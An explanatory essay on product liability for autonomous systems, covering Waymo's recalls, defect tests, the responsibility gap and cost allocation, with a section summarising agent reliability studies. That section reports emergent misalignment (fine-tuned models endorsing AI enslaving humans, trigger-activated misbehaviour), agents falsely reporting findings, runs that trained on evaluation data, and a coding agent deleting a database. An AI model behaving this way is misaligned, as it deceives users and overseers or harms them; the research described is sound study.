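# How much safety to expect from autonomous systems that their manufacturers do not fully control

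## What manufacturers control, and what changes when a product makes decisions

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for the harm their unsafe products cause. Courts developed much of it in the twentieth century around bottles, tools and cars, whose behaviour the manufacturer settles before selling them. Autonomous systems fit that pattern less well because they choose their actions by rules that nobody wrote out in full beforehand. Examples include self-driving cars, some medical software and general-purpose AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The manufacturers of these systems (including software developers) cannot foresee every decision the systems will make, but they can often monitor and change them long after they go into use. Lawyers, engineers and regulators disagree about how much safety the public can reasonably expect from such products, and part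 of the disagreement is about what counts as a manufacturer's control.

### A drill and a driverless car

The manufacturer of a power drill chooses the motor, gearing, switch and housing, which determine what the drill does when someone pulls the trigger. The buyer decides what to drill, how hard to press and when to let go. After the sale, the manufacturer can publish a warning or recall the drill, but it cannot see how the buyer uses the drill or change it remotely.

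This ordinary case already involves three kinds of control. Control over behaviour is the manufacturer's ability to determine and foresee what the product will do. Control in use is the ability to steer or stop the product while it operates, which traditionally belongs to the user. Control after sale is the manufacturer's ability to monitor, update or restrict a product already in use. With a drill, the manufacturer has almost all the control over behaviour but almost none after sale, and the user has almost all the control in use.

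The user of a self-driving car has less control in use as the level of automation rises. The engineering body SAE International grades vehicles from level 0, with no automation, to level 5. Carnat explains in *The Notion of Defectiveness Applied to Autonomous Vehicles* that the human driver monitors the road at levels 1 and 2, and the system does so from level 3 up. At level 3 the driver must still be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver within certain areas and conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi service with level 4 cars. Its passengers have about as much control over the braking as passengers in any other taxi. Some control in use passes to the company, whose remote staff can supply information when the software requests help with an unusual scene, but the software still makes the driving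 decisions.

Manufacturers also have less control over how a product behaves when it makes decisions, though they keep more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the company's account of how it shapes the driving. An AI "critic" scans millions of miles of driving a week for bad behaviour. Automated tools extract and label the relevant data, engineers retrain the driving models on it, and the new version goes through simulation and a safety review. In the car, a separate layer checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks the ones that fail. The company therefore chooses the sensors, the training data and the hard limits, but not the particular manoeuvre when a cyclist swerves out from behind a van.

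Waymo concedes that it cannot find every rare situation by driving on real roads, so it simulates many of them. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a company executive says that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car in traffic has no refresh button. The executive was arguing for Waymo's layered design against rivals that rely on a single model from camera to steering wheel, so the company's praise of that design deserves some caution. Its admission that its road testing misses rare events is easier to believe, since it gains little by making it.

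Control after sale, by contrast, grows greatly. In 2016 a Google self-driving car hit a bus at 2 mph because its software had wrongly predicted what the bus would do. Google accepted fault and said it was changing the software, a remedy that could reach every car running the same code. Ten years later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Regulators now expect manufacturers to use this control. A United Nations framework for automated driving, described in AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, requires safety management throughout the system's life.

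The Waymo recalls also show that a manufacturer can have complete access to a system after sale and still not know how to make it behave as intended. The two latest recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways, as Sinkewicz (2026) notes in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Earlier in the year, the company had already recalled cars that drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. At the end of November, one of the two new recalls still had no fix. In August, Waymo had cited a police officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language models, which reason over images and text together, help the car interpret.

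Waymo is also an extreme case, because it operates the cars itself. A company that sells its system to the public depends on owners to install updates, and other firms may modify the software. The European Commission's *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018) raises both possibilities and adds that new code that closes a safety hole may also add or remove features and so create new risks.

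### Automated, autonomous and still learning

An automated system follows preset instructions, however long and complicated they are. A drone that flew into a crane in England in 2017 is a fair example, although the European Commission discusses it under the heading of autonomous drones. The crane had been put up after the drone was programmed and was not in its onboard data. Anyone who knew about both the crane and the data could have predicted the crash.

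An autonomous system, in the stricter sense, can make some decisions of its own, an ability that today usually comes from machine learning. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that programmers write the steps of a conventional program, whereas in machine learning they supply examples and a training procedure fits a mathematical model to them. The result is a function $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is what the sensors pick up, $y$ is the action, and $\theta$ stands for the many numbers that training has set. The manufacturer can inspect every number in $\theta$ and still not know what $y$ will be in a scene that nobody has tested.

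Fernández Llorca and colleagues trace the surprises to two main sources. The training data may contain few examples of some kinds of situation, so the model's output in them is close to a guess. Or the model may fit its training examples too closely and go wrong on new cases that look much like them. Either way, a tiny change in the input can produce an abrupt change in the action. Some models also carry an internal state from one moment to the next, so the same input can lead to different actions at different times.

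All of this applies to a system whose $\theta$ is fixed at release. A system that keeps learning in operation adds a further difficulty, because $\theta$ keeps changing. Two cars of the same model would come to behave differently if one drove in Phoenix and the other in Boston, and new learning can suddenly erase old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A certificate for the car as it left the factory would soon be out of date.

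Vehicle regulators have tended to oppose this kind of learning for that reason. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that by 2021 the United Nations working party on automated vehicles had reached a preliminary consensus that rules should not allow it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records a meeting at which the expert from OICA, the car manufacturers' international association, supported requiring approval for each new version of safety-relevant AI software before deployment. The working party's later draft guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would also require renewed certification before an update significantly changes a certified function. An earlier discussion, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguished learning in an individual vehicle from learning across a fleet, meaning all the copies of a system that run the same software. Waymo uses fleet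 learning. It gathers experience from all its cars, retrains centrally and tests the new version before release.

Contrary to the popular picture, cars therefore mostly do not learn unsafe behavior after they leave the factory. When a fixed system makes a decision that nobody foresaw, it was already disposed to make that decision on the day of release. This weakens the manufacturer's excuse that the product changed after it was sold, but the manufacturer can still argue that no test it could have run would have found the problem.

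### Fault, defect and the two tests

Legal answers range from negligence to strict liability. Under negligence, a manufacturer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A drill maker, for example, pays if it skipped tests that would have revealed a sticking switch. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault. In many countries, the operator of an aircraft that falls on a house pays for the damage even if the aircraft was well maintained.

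*Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (Traynor, 1963), the case that established strict liability for products in American law, concerned a power tool. In 1955, William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. He later bought the lathe attachments, and while he was turning a large piece of wood, it flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that weak set screws had let ordinary vibration loosen the machine, and that firmer fastenings would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court of California upheld the jury's award of $65,000. It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when it markets a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. Traynor, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the manufacturer should bear the cost of such injuries rather than the injured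 people "who are powerless to protect themselves".

That rule never made manufacturers pay for every injury. Someone who drills through a thumb with a perfectly good drill gets nothing, because there is no defect, meaning a shortfall in safety that makes the manufacturer liable. American law distinguishes three types:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a particular unit or batch, such as one drill with a cracked housing.
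- A design defect runs through the whole product line, like the Shopsmith's set screws.
- A warning defect is missing information, as when a company sells a driver-assistance system without telling drivers to keep watching the road.

Carnat expects manufacturing defects to cause little legal uncertainty for self-driving cars, since such defects mostly affect hardware. Copies of the software are identical, so if one car misreads a closed lane, every car with the same software and sensors would probably misread it in the same spot. This is why Waymo had to recall all 4,488 cars. Disputes about machine decisions will therefore mostly concern design, where courts have the most trouble defining a defect.

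They have two main tests. Under the consumer expectation test, which European law adopted in 1985 and keeps in the 2024 EU Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A drill that gives its user an electric shock through the handle fails this test. The judge considers what the public at large may legitimately expect, not what the individual victim hoped for, given how the seller presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it and when it came on the market. A product is not defective merely because it is dangerous. Carnat points out that tobacco and alcohol do harm but are not defective, because society accepts their risks.

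American courts mostly judge designs by the risk-utility test. A product fails this test if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided foreseeable harm at acceptable cost. For example, if firmer fastenings would add $2 to the price of a lathe and prevent injuries costing an average of $5 per lathe sold, a lathe without them is defective. If they would add $10, it probably is not.

Carnat considers both tests inadequate for self-driving cars, the European one because it leads to unreasonably high expectations and the American one because it ties safety to market forces. Both complaints are fair, but they support opposite changes. If a car moves off while a police officer is signalling it to stay, a court applying the expectation test could quickly find a defect, since people expect cars to obey the police. It could do so without learning whether anyone can build a car that always does.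 A court applying the risk-utility test would ask which other training data or model would have prevented the error, and at what cost. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that proving such an alternative can be a huge burden for a victim, and sometimes impossible.

Product liability lies between strict liability and negligence for the same reason. As under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but does have to prove a defect. Proving a design defect often means showing what the manufacturer could reasonably have done instead, which is close to proving carelessness. In practice, how strict the rule is depends on how readily courts find a defect. Manufacturers would be close to strictly liable if courts treated every crash of a driverless car as proof of one. If victims instead had to identify a better algorithm, the rule would be close to negligence,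 and perhaps harder on them than negligence is.

### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that nobody should be held responsible for what they could not foresee. It underlies negligence law and remains part of the risk-utility test, which counts only foreseeable harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that courts will hold a defendant liable only for results it could have foreseen and prevented. On this view, a manufacturer that trained its system carefully, simulated billions of miles and installed a backstop has done everything that could be expected of it, and making it pay for an error in a situation nobody had anticipated would penalize it for bad luck.

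The opposite intuition is that whoever sells a machine that makes decisions should be held responsible for them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe the level of autonomy as a design variable, so the product's unpredictability is at least partly the result of someone's choice, and the seller earns money from that choice. The passenger has given up control in use and the pedestrian never had any, so both are in much the same position that Traynor described. Economists who study liability would add that the cost of harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply.

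Older law gives some support to each side. The European Commission notes that national laws often hold people liable for harm caused by animals, children or pupils in their charge, because the behaviour is unpredictable and the supervisor is best placed to prevent it. Liability for animals is often strict, but in some countries parents and teachers can avoid liability by proving that they could not have prevented the damage. A driverless car resembles an animal kept for its owner's benefit, but it also resembles a pupil, since someone trained it and then let it act alone.

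Much of the disagreement is about what a manufacturer has to foresee. Waymo could certainly have known that one of its cars would eventually misread an officer, but not which car, which officer or when. People who think the mistake was unforeseeable are considering the single decision, while those who think it was foreseeable are considering the general risk. Control after sale complicates both views, because by April the company has a record of a mistake that nobody could have predicted in March, and the same software is still driving every other car.

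## Technical tests of how far developers can predict and shape a system's decisions

Experiments can partly show how far a developer can foresee a trained system's behaviour. Researchers can give a system the same task many times and count how often the result changes, or train it on one narrow subject and look for changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Most recent experiments use agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, because these agents are cheap to run again under the same conditions. The results apply only partly to cars, though both kinds of system learn their behaviour from examples.

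### Why training gives less control than programming

Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, explain that engineers can describe a household thermostat with three parameters, and that turning the dial further brings a bigger surge of heat. If the engineers used a deep neural network with millions of parameters instead, they could not say what a slightly different setting would do unless they had already tried that exact setting. That last claim is a little overstated, since trained networks usually behave sensibly between the examples they have seen. But nobody can guarantee that they will, whereas traditional control theory offers such guarantees for simple systems.

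Developers of a trained system can't correct a mistake by editing a written rule, as programmers can when they have written one. Smart and colleagues imagine a detector that labels red apples as people in red shirts. Its developers would add many pictures of apples marked "not human", train the detector again and test whether it had improved. The article compares this work to coaching. Nobody wrote the rule the detector then follows, and the rule holds only for pictures that resemble the training pictures, in a sense nobody can state exactly.

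Once in use, systems receive inputs that differ from the examples their developers used. In 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on a floor mat, and paramedics had to free her. Smart and colleagues suggest that its designers may never have thought of people sleeping on the floor, which is less common in Europe and the Americas. Simulation can only partly prepare a system for such inputs. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent "reality gap" in which models trained purely in simulation often fail to act as intended in the physical world. The same gap presumably limits how much Waymo can learn from simulating rare events.

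A program's improvements can shrink even on data from just a year later. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), coding agents used data on flights from 2005 and 2006 to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. On a million flights from 2007, the agents' programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting version.

As the first section explained, small changes in input can change a system's output, and with language models a change of wording is enough. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two sets of tasks, rewording each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning. For example, "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same action. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes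 its scores, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy after the rewording. Most of them coped almost perfectly with broken tools and failed connections, though a designer might expect those to cause more trouble.

Language-model agents are also unpredictable in a way that the robots of 2021 were not. Smart and colleagues could still write that software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each from candidates to which it has assigned probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely candidate, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Rabanser and colleagues point out that results vary even then. Servers handle many requests at once, and the load affects the order in which they add up long sums. Because of rounding,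 the totals then differ slightly, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied candidates.

A one-word change can matter more in an agent's output than in a chatbot's, because the agent acts on what it writes. A different search term can bring up a different page, which can lead to a different next step. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on this variability, gives the example of a coding agent that inspects different files and writes a different repair when given the same reported fault again. If each step of a task has an independent 0.5% chance of going differently, the chance of at least one change over 50 steps is $1 - 0.995^{50}$, or about 22%.

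### The same task, many times

Rabanser and colleagues measured this by giving each agent every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. One set, GAIA, has 165 questions that call for web browsing and work with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks whose answer keys had passed an independent check. If $p$ is the share of the five attempts that succeed, the consistency score for a task is

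$$(2p - 1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it. A task it solves in four of five attempts scores 0.36, and one it solves in three of five scores 0.04. The team corrected this formula after readers noticed that an earlier version gave zero to every task with mixed results.

The 15 agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent can score high by being consistently bad. The least accurate agent, which gets 17% of tasks right, scores 0.80, while one that gets half of them right scores 0.55.

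Newer models have become much more accurate but only slightly more consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 60.3% of τ-bench's airline tasks right, with a consistency of 0.795 (Princeton, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). The later GPT-5.5 got 79.5% right, with a consistency of 0.829 (Princeton, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). With five attempts per task, a consistency of 0.829 means that GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on between 73% and 82% of the tasks, and mixed results on the rest.

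More recent models are also inconsistent on a different kind of work. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents simulated investment returns and asked whether they could forecast the returns better than a simple historical average. When the same agent analysed the same data twice, its conclusions differed 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

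When a test is repeated, an agent's overall success rate is far more stable than its results on individual tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, ran its whole procedure three times for each of two models, and the standard deviations of their success rates were only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent solved 88 of 100 tasks in one run and 91 in the next, but it failed six tasks it had previously solved and solved nine it had previously failed. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web software, compared two runs of the same model on 980 tasks and found that 113 results changed between pass and fail.

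The reason is statistical. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, its overall success rate will typically vary by about 4 percentage points from run to run. With 10,000 tasks, it will vary by about 0.4 points, though the result on each task is just as uncertain. The difference between what an agent can do and what it will do is especially clear on hard tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and scheduling problems like those businesses face, one agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three identical runs, but only 14 in all three.

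Rates are harder to estimate when failures are rare or the group of tasks is small. In *WatchPoint*, the success rate on some individual projects went from 25% to zero between runs even though nothing had changed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. In 10 of the 312 runs, the delivered program broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation. At that rate, a developer who tried an agent 20 times would have about an even chance of seeing no violation, and would need about 92 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A quick look at the best scores would also have misled the developer, because the top seven all came from runs that broke the rules.

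### Narrow training, broad changes

Repeated runs test a system that stays the same, but manufacturers keep changing their systems, and a change meant for one kind of behaviour can affect others. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on new examples. The examples were 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers asserted that AI should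 enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching purposes. A developer who checked only the code could therefore not have told the harmful training set from the harmless one. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the examples influences the model. Some of their models misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. A tester who did not know the trigger could easily have passed these models.

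Later work makes the effect look less uniform. The 20% rate comes from eight selected questions, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of that apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back.

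This brittleness is little comfort to a manufacturer, because an effect that appears or vanishes with the length of the examples is harder to foresee than one that always appears. Nobody would deliberately train a commercial model on insecure code, but Betley and colleagues cite other work in which bad medical advice, or examples of a model cheating at its assigned task, triggered the effect. Either could get into a training set by accident.

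Researchers still disagree about why training a model on bad examples of a narrow task also changes its behaviour elsewhere. One explanation is that the model infers from the examples what sort of author it is meant to imitate, and then imitates that author everywhere. Another is that some of the internal changes that serve the narrow task also control unrelated behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that supporters of the rival explanations have used different models, data and code, so nobody can yet test one explanation against another.

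Still, there are signs that prediction is improving. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity that was present in one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to the model without fine-tuning produced the misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. If these results hold for commercial models, developers could screen for a side effect that surprised researchers in 2025.

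### What developers can still decide

Developers can influence how often a system makes a given kind of mistake even when they can't predict its decisions. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, consistency improved little over two years of new models, but recent models were noticeably better at estimating their own overall chances of success and at following a task's rules, for example by refunding the correct amount. The share of tasks without a rule violation ranges from 67% to 99% across the 15 agents, according to Princeton.

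The 67% belongs to the least accurate agent, so part of that range probably reflects ability rather than any choice about safety. The judge was another language model, which can itself make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues take the uneven progress as a sign that developers deliberately trained for the qualities that improved, but they could not confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private.

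Liu's experiment gives more direct evidence because it isolates the effect of a single choice. In 110 of the simulated data sets there was nothing to find, but Opus, Sol and Terra reported a successful forecast in 34%, 20% and 41% of them, respectively. Liu then added one sentence telling the agents to report success only if the evidence met a standard statistical threshold after allowing for everything they had tried. The false reports fell to 3%, 0% and 1%.

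The added caution also made the agents miss more real signals. When a real signal was present, Opus's detection rate dropped from 74% to 45%, Terra's from 71% to 15% and Sol's from 59% to 6%. Liu notes that nobody could have inferred these losses from the agents' earlier false-alarm rates. Users can also change how often an agent reports a signal. In a separate experiment, Terra reached a positive conclusion 34% of the time when told that success was very unlikely, and 87% of the time when told that earlier research had found a real signal. A developer who ships an agent with a cautious instruction therefore cannot count on the agent to stay cautious with every request.

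Smart and colleagues base a theory of fault on what developers do control. Developers cannot make a robot fully predictable, but they can decide how much to test it, find out where its behaviour stops being reliable, and tell buyers and users about those limits. If a car has been tested thoroughly on paved roads but becomes erratic on grass, its maker can restrict it to paved roads or warn the owner. A developer is at fault for failing to test or warn, so a court doesn't have to ask whether anyone could have predicted the particular swerve. On this view, only "unknown unknowns" are truly unforeseeable. Smart and colleagues offer the theory as an addition to strict liability, which they accept may be the better rule in some contexts.

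The theory works best for a product with a narrow purpose and an informed user. A warning about grass does not protect a pedestrian who never read it. A general-purpose agent accepts almost any request in ordinary language, so its developer would struggle to list the conditions it has tested. Testing also protects people only to the extent that the tests, which developers choose, resemble real use.

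Developers have more control over whether to release a system than over any other decision. Rabanser and colleagues argue that more autonomous systems should have to be more reliable. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but they consider it unacceptable working on its own. They also match three publicised failures, including a coding agent's deletion of a company's database, to tests they believe would have exposed each weakness before release. They chose the tests after the failures and did not run them on those products, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

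A developer can also build checks around a system whose decisions it cannot predict. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reliably improved the delivered program by making a few attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules and keeping the best of the rest. Disagreement between attempts is also a useful warning. In the 8,000 runs of *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents were right 82–87% of the time on tasks where they took at most two different routes, and 41–65% of the time where they took four or more. Harder tasks produce more routes, which explains part of the difference. Repetition suits research or coding better than driving, because a car gets only one attempt at a junction.

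### Three meanings of "unforeseeable"

A developer who calls a harmful decision unforeseeable may mean that nobody could have predicted this particular decision, that nobody knew the system could fail in this way, or that nobody knew how often it would. The experiments have different implications for each claim.

These results strongly support the claim that developers cannot predict particular decisions. If the same agent with the same data changes its conclusion up to a fifth of the time, its developer cannot tell by inspecting it what it will conclude on a given occasion. Mukherjee and Chang (2025) make a broader claim in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, that predicting how an agent will carry out a request is "difficult, if not impossible". That is too sweeping for situations the developer has tested. GPT-5.5 had the same result in all five attempts on at least 73%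 of the airline tasks, including any that it always failed. A developer who has seen a system fail the same test five times has reason to expect a sixth failure.

The claim that a type of failure was unforeseeable is true less often, and it stops being true once the failure becomes public. A company that fine-tuned a model on flawed code in 2024 had little reason to expect the model to give advice about hitmen. After Betley and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, a developer had reason to test for it. The development risk defence excuses defects that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover, so manufacturers who rely on it need a claim of this kind. Most failures in these experiments would not qualify, because developers have long known that language models make up facts, misread instructions and cut corners. Similarly, well before some of its cars failed to stay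 stopped for police hand signals, Waymo knew that its software had to handle them.

Not knowing a system's failure rate is usually a developer's weakest excuse, because repeated tests measure rates better than they measure anything else. For a defined set of tasks, a developer that doesn't know the rate has often just not run the system enough times. Open-ended agents are an exception. Rabanser and colleagues explain that engineers define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. Applying this definition requires agreement on what counts as a failure, how often each kind of demand will arise and what the conditions are, and none of these is settled for a general-purpose agent. A driverless taxi in a mapped district comes much closer to meeting these requirements, since its operator can count collisions and miles.

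Very rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. A developer that runs $n$ independent trials without a failure can be about 95% confident only that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Showing with the same confidence that a dangerous mistake happens less than once in a million trips would take about three million trips without one. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which no manufacturer could establish by flying. Aircraft makers support that figure by analysing software that behaves the same way every time, but a trained network is much harder to analyse. After an update, some of the earlier trials may also no longer count as evidence.

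## Who should bear a risk that nobody fully controls

Testing can lower a system's failure rate but not to zero, so some harm remains even when the manufacturer has taken every sensible precaution. The injured person bears the cost of that harm unless the law moves it to the user, the manufacturer or a common fund. Philosophers have mostly asked who can fairly be held responsible, while economists have asked which rule keeps the total cost of accidents and precautions lowest.

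### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument for holding nobody responsible comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias, a computer programmer who became a philosopher, starts from five premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for a machine that works as described and the manufacturer for one that doesn't.
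3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so its manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. Society cannot give such machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of machine actions. In one example, a lift in an office tower learns the building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually settle into the best possible pattern, but it could not have predicted or prevented that wait. Some errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by making them.

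The premise about learning during operation no longer describes most vehicles, because their manufacturers freeze the software before release. This barely weakens the argument, since developers cannot predict the particular decisions of a frozen network either. The notion of control is more doubtful. In a footnote, Matthias considers a manufacturer that knows that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and replies that this figure does not guarantee against errors. Such a manufacturer cannot rule out an error on any given afternoon, but it knows fairly well what risk it is exposing its customers to.

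Matthias concedes in another footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point". For liability law it is close to the main point, because a court can order a company to pay for the consequences of a sale without deciding who was to blame for what the lift did.

### Releasing the system is a decision too

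Critics of Matthias emphasize that concession. A lift company can estimate how often its product will strand people, and then sell it, restrict it or keep working on it. It knows the relevant facts and has alternatives, so it meets Matthias's own condition for responsibility. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) therefore deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They worry instead about a "control gap", which arises when people build a machine whose risk is higher than is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent.

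Matthias could still appeal to necessity, since there may have been no safer system to sell. But society's need for a product doesn't settle who should pay for its accidents. Some countries hold the operators of nuclear power plants strictly liable even though they want the electricity (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*). The usual reason for strict liability is that the operator created the risk and profits from it.

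Even so, part of the gap may remain. For Matthias, responsibility includes being able to explain one's intentions and being a fair target for resentment, and a compensation payment provides neither. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* warns against both dismissing the gap as a false problem and expecting new legal tools alone to solve it. Matthias's concern seems to have moved towards corporate power. In The Irish Times (2023), he argued that nobody can close the gap without taking on the big technology firms and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

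### Dogs, children and employees

The law already makes people answer for animals and children they do not fully control (see the first section). A post on the blog of the Frankfurt School, a German business school, argues that we can hold a dog's owner, breeder or trainer morally responsible for damage the dog does, and a machine's users, designers and manufacturers responsible in the same way.

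A driverless taxi is more like an employee than a dog or a pupil. Employees use their own judgement for their employer's benefit, often out of the employer's sight. The employer selects and trains them, and can dismiss them. Buiten and colleagues describe two rules for the harm employees cause. Under one, the employer can avoid liability by proving that it took appropriate care in choosing and managing the employee, while under the other it pays however careful it was. The comparison is limited because in many countries an employer is liable only if the employee acted wrongfully, so a court would first have to decide what counts as a wrongful decision by software.

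Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue against treating robots like animals, although Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, finds only some of their objections convincing. One difference that clearly matters for liability is that a car's manufacturer chose its sensors, training data and hard limits, whereas a dog's owner did not choose how the dog's brain works. If the law can hold the dog's owner liable despite such limited control, the manufacturer has an even weaker claim to be let off.

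These comparisons show that lack of control does not always excuse people from paying. They help much less in choosing between the manufacturer and the user, because the buyer of a robot resembles the dog's owner and its manufacturer resembles the trainer. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks that scholars exaggerate how new the problem is. Courts already decide medical negligence cases in which nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

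### The cheapest avoider

Economists usually answer that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, known as the cheapest avoider, should pay for it. Owners can replace worn tyres much more cheaply than manufacturers can develop tyres that never wear out, so owners should pay for accidents caused by bald tyres. If a driverless taxi misreads a police officer's signal, the manufacturer should pay, because it can retrain the model, whereas the passenger could have prevented the mistake only by not taking the taxi.

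If everyone involved could bargain easily, it would matter less whom the law made bear the risk, because that party could pay whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost to do so. A manufacturer and its sensor supplier can make that kind of contract. Pedestrians can't negotiate with every company whose machines they might meet, so the law's allocation of risk between them and those companies usually stands.

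Suppose a company makes delivery robots that will each cause an average of €100 of harm to pedestrians over their lifetime. A better sensor costs €40 and would cut the expected harm to €50. A backup sensor costs a further €30 but would prevent only another €20 of harm.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €100 | €100 |
| Better sensor | €40 | €50 | €90 |
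| Better sensor and backup | €70 | €30 | €100 |

Society as a whole does best with the better sensor and no backup. Under negligence, a court would expect the manufacturer to fit the better sensor, because it saves more than it costs. The manufacturer would rather spend €40 than owe an average of €100, so it fits the sensor and has no further liability. The injured pedestrians bear the remaining €50.

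Under pure strict liability, which requires no proof of a defect, the manufacturer pays for all the harm. It therefore chooses the option with the lowest figure in the last column, which is again to fit only the better sensor. It spends €40 on the sensor and an average of €50 on compensation. The robot is exactly as safe as under negligence, and the only difference is who pays for the remaining harm. Buiten and colleagues derive the same result algebraically for a firm that has already decided to sell.

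The two rules lead to different sales. If each robot costs €500 to build before any precautions, and competition keeps prices down to costs, it sells for €540 under negligence and €590 under strict liability. A shop that would gain €560 from owning a robot would not buy one at €590. At €540 it would buy one and be €20 better off, but pedestrians would bear €50 of harm, so society would lose €30.

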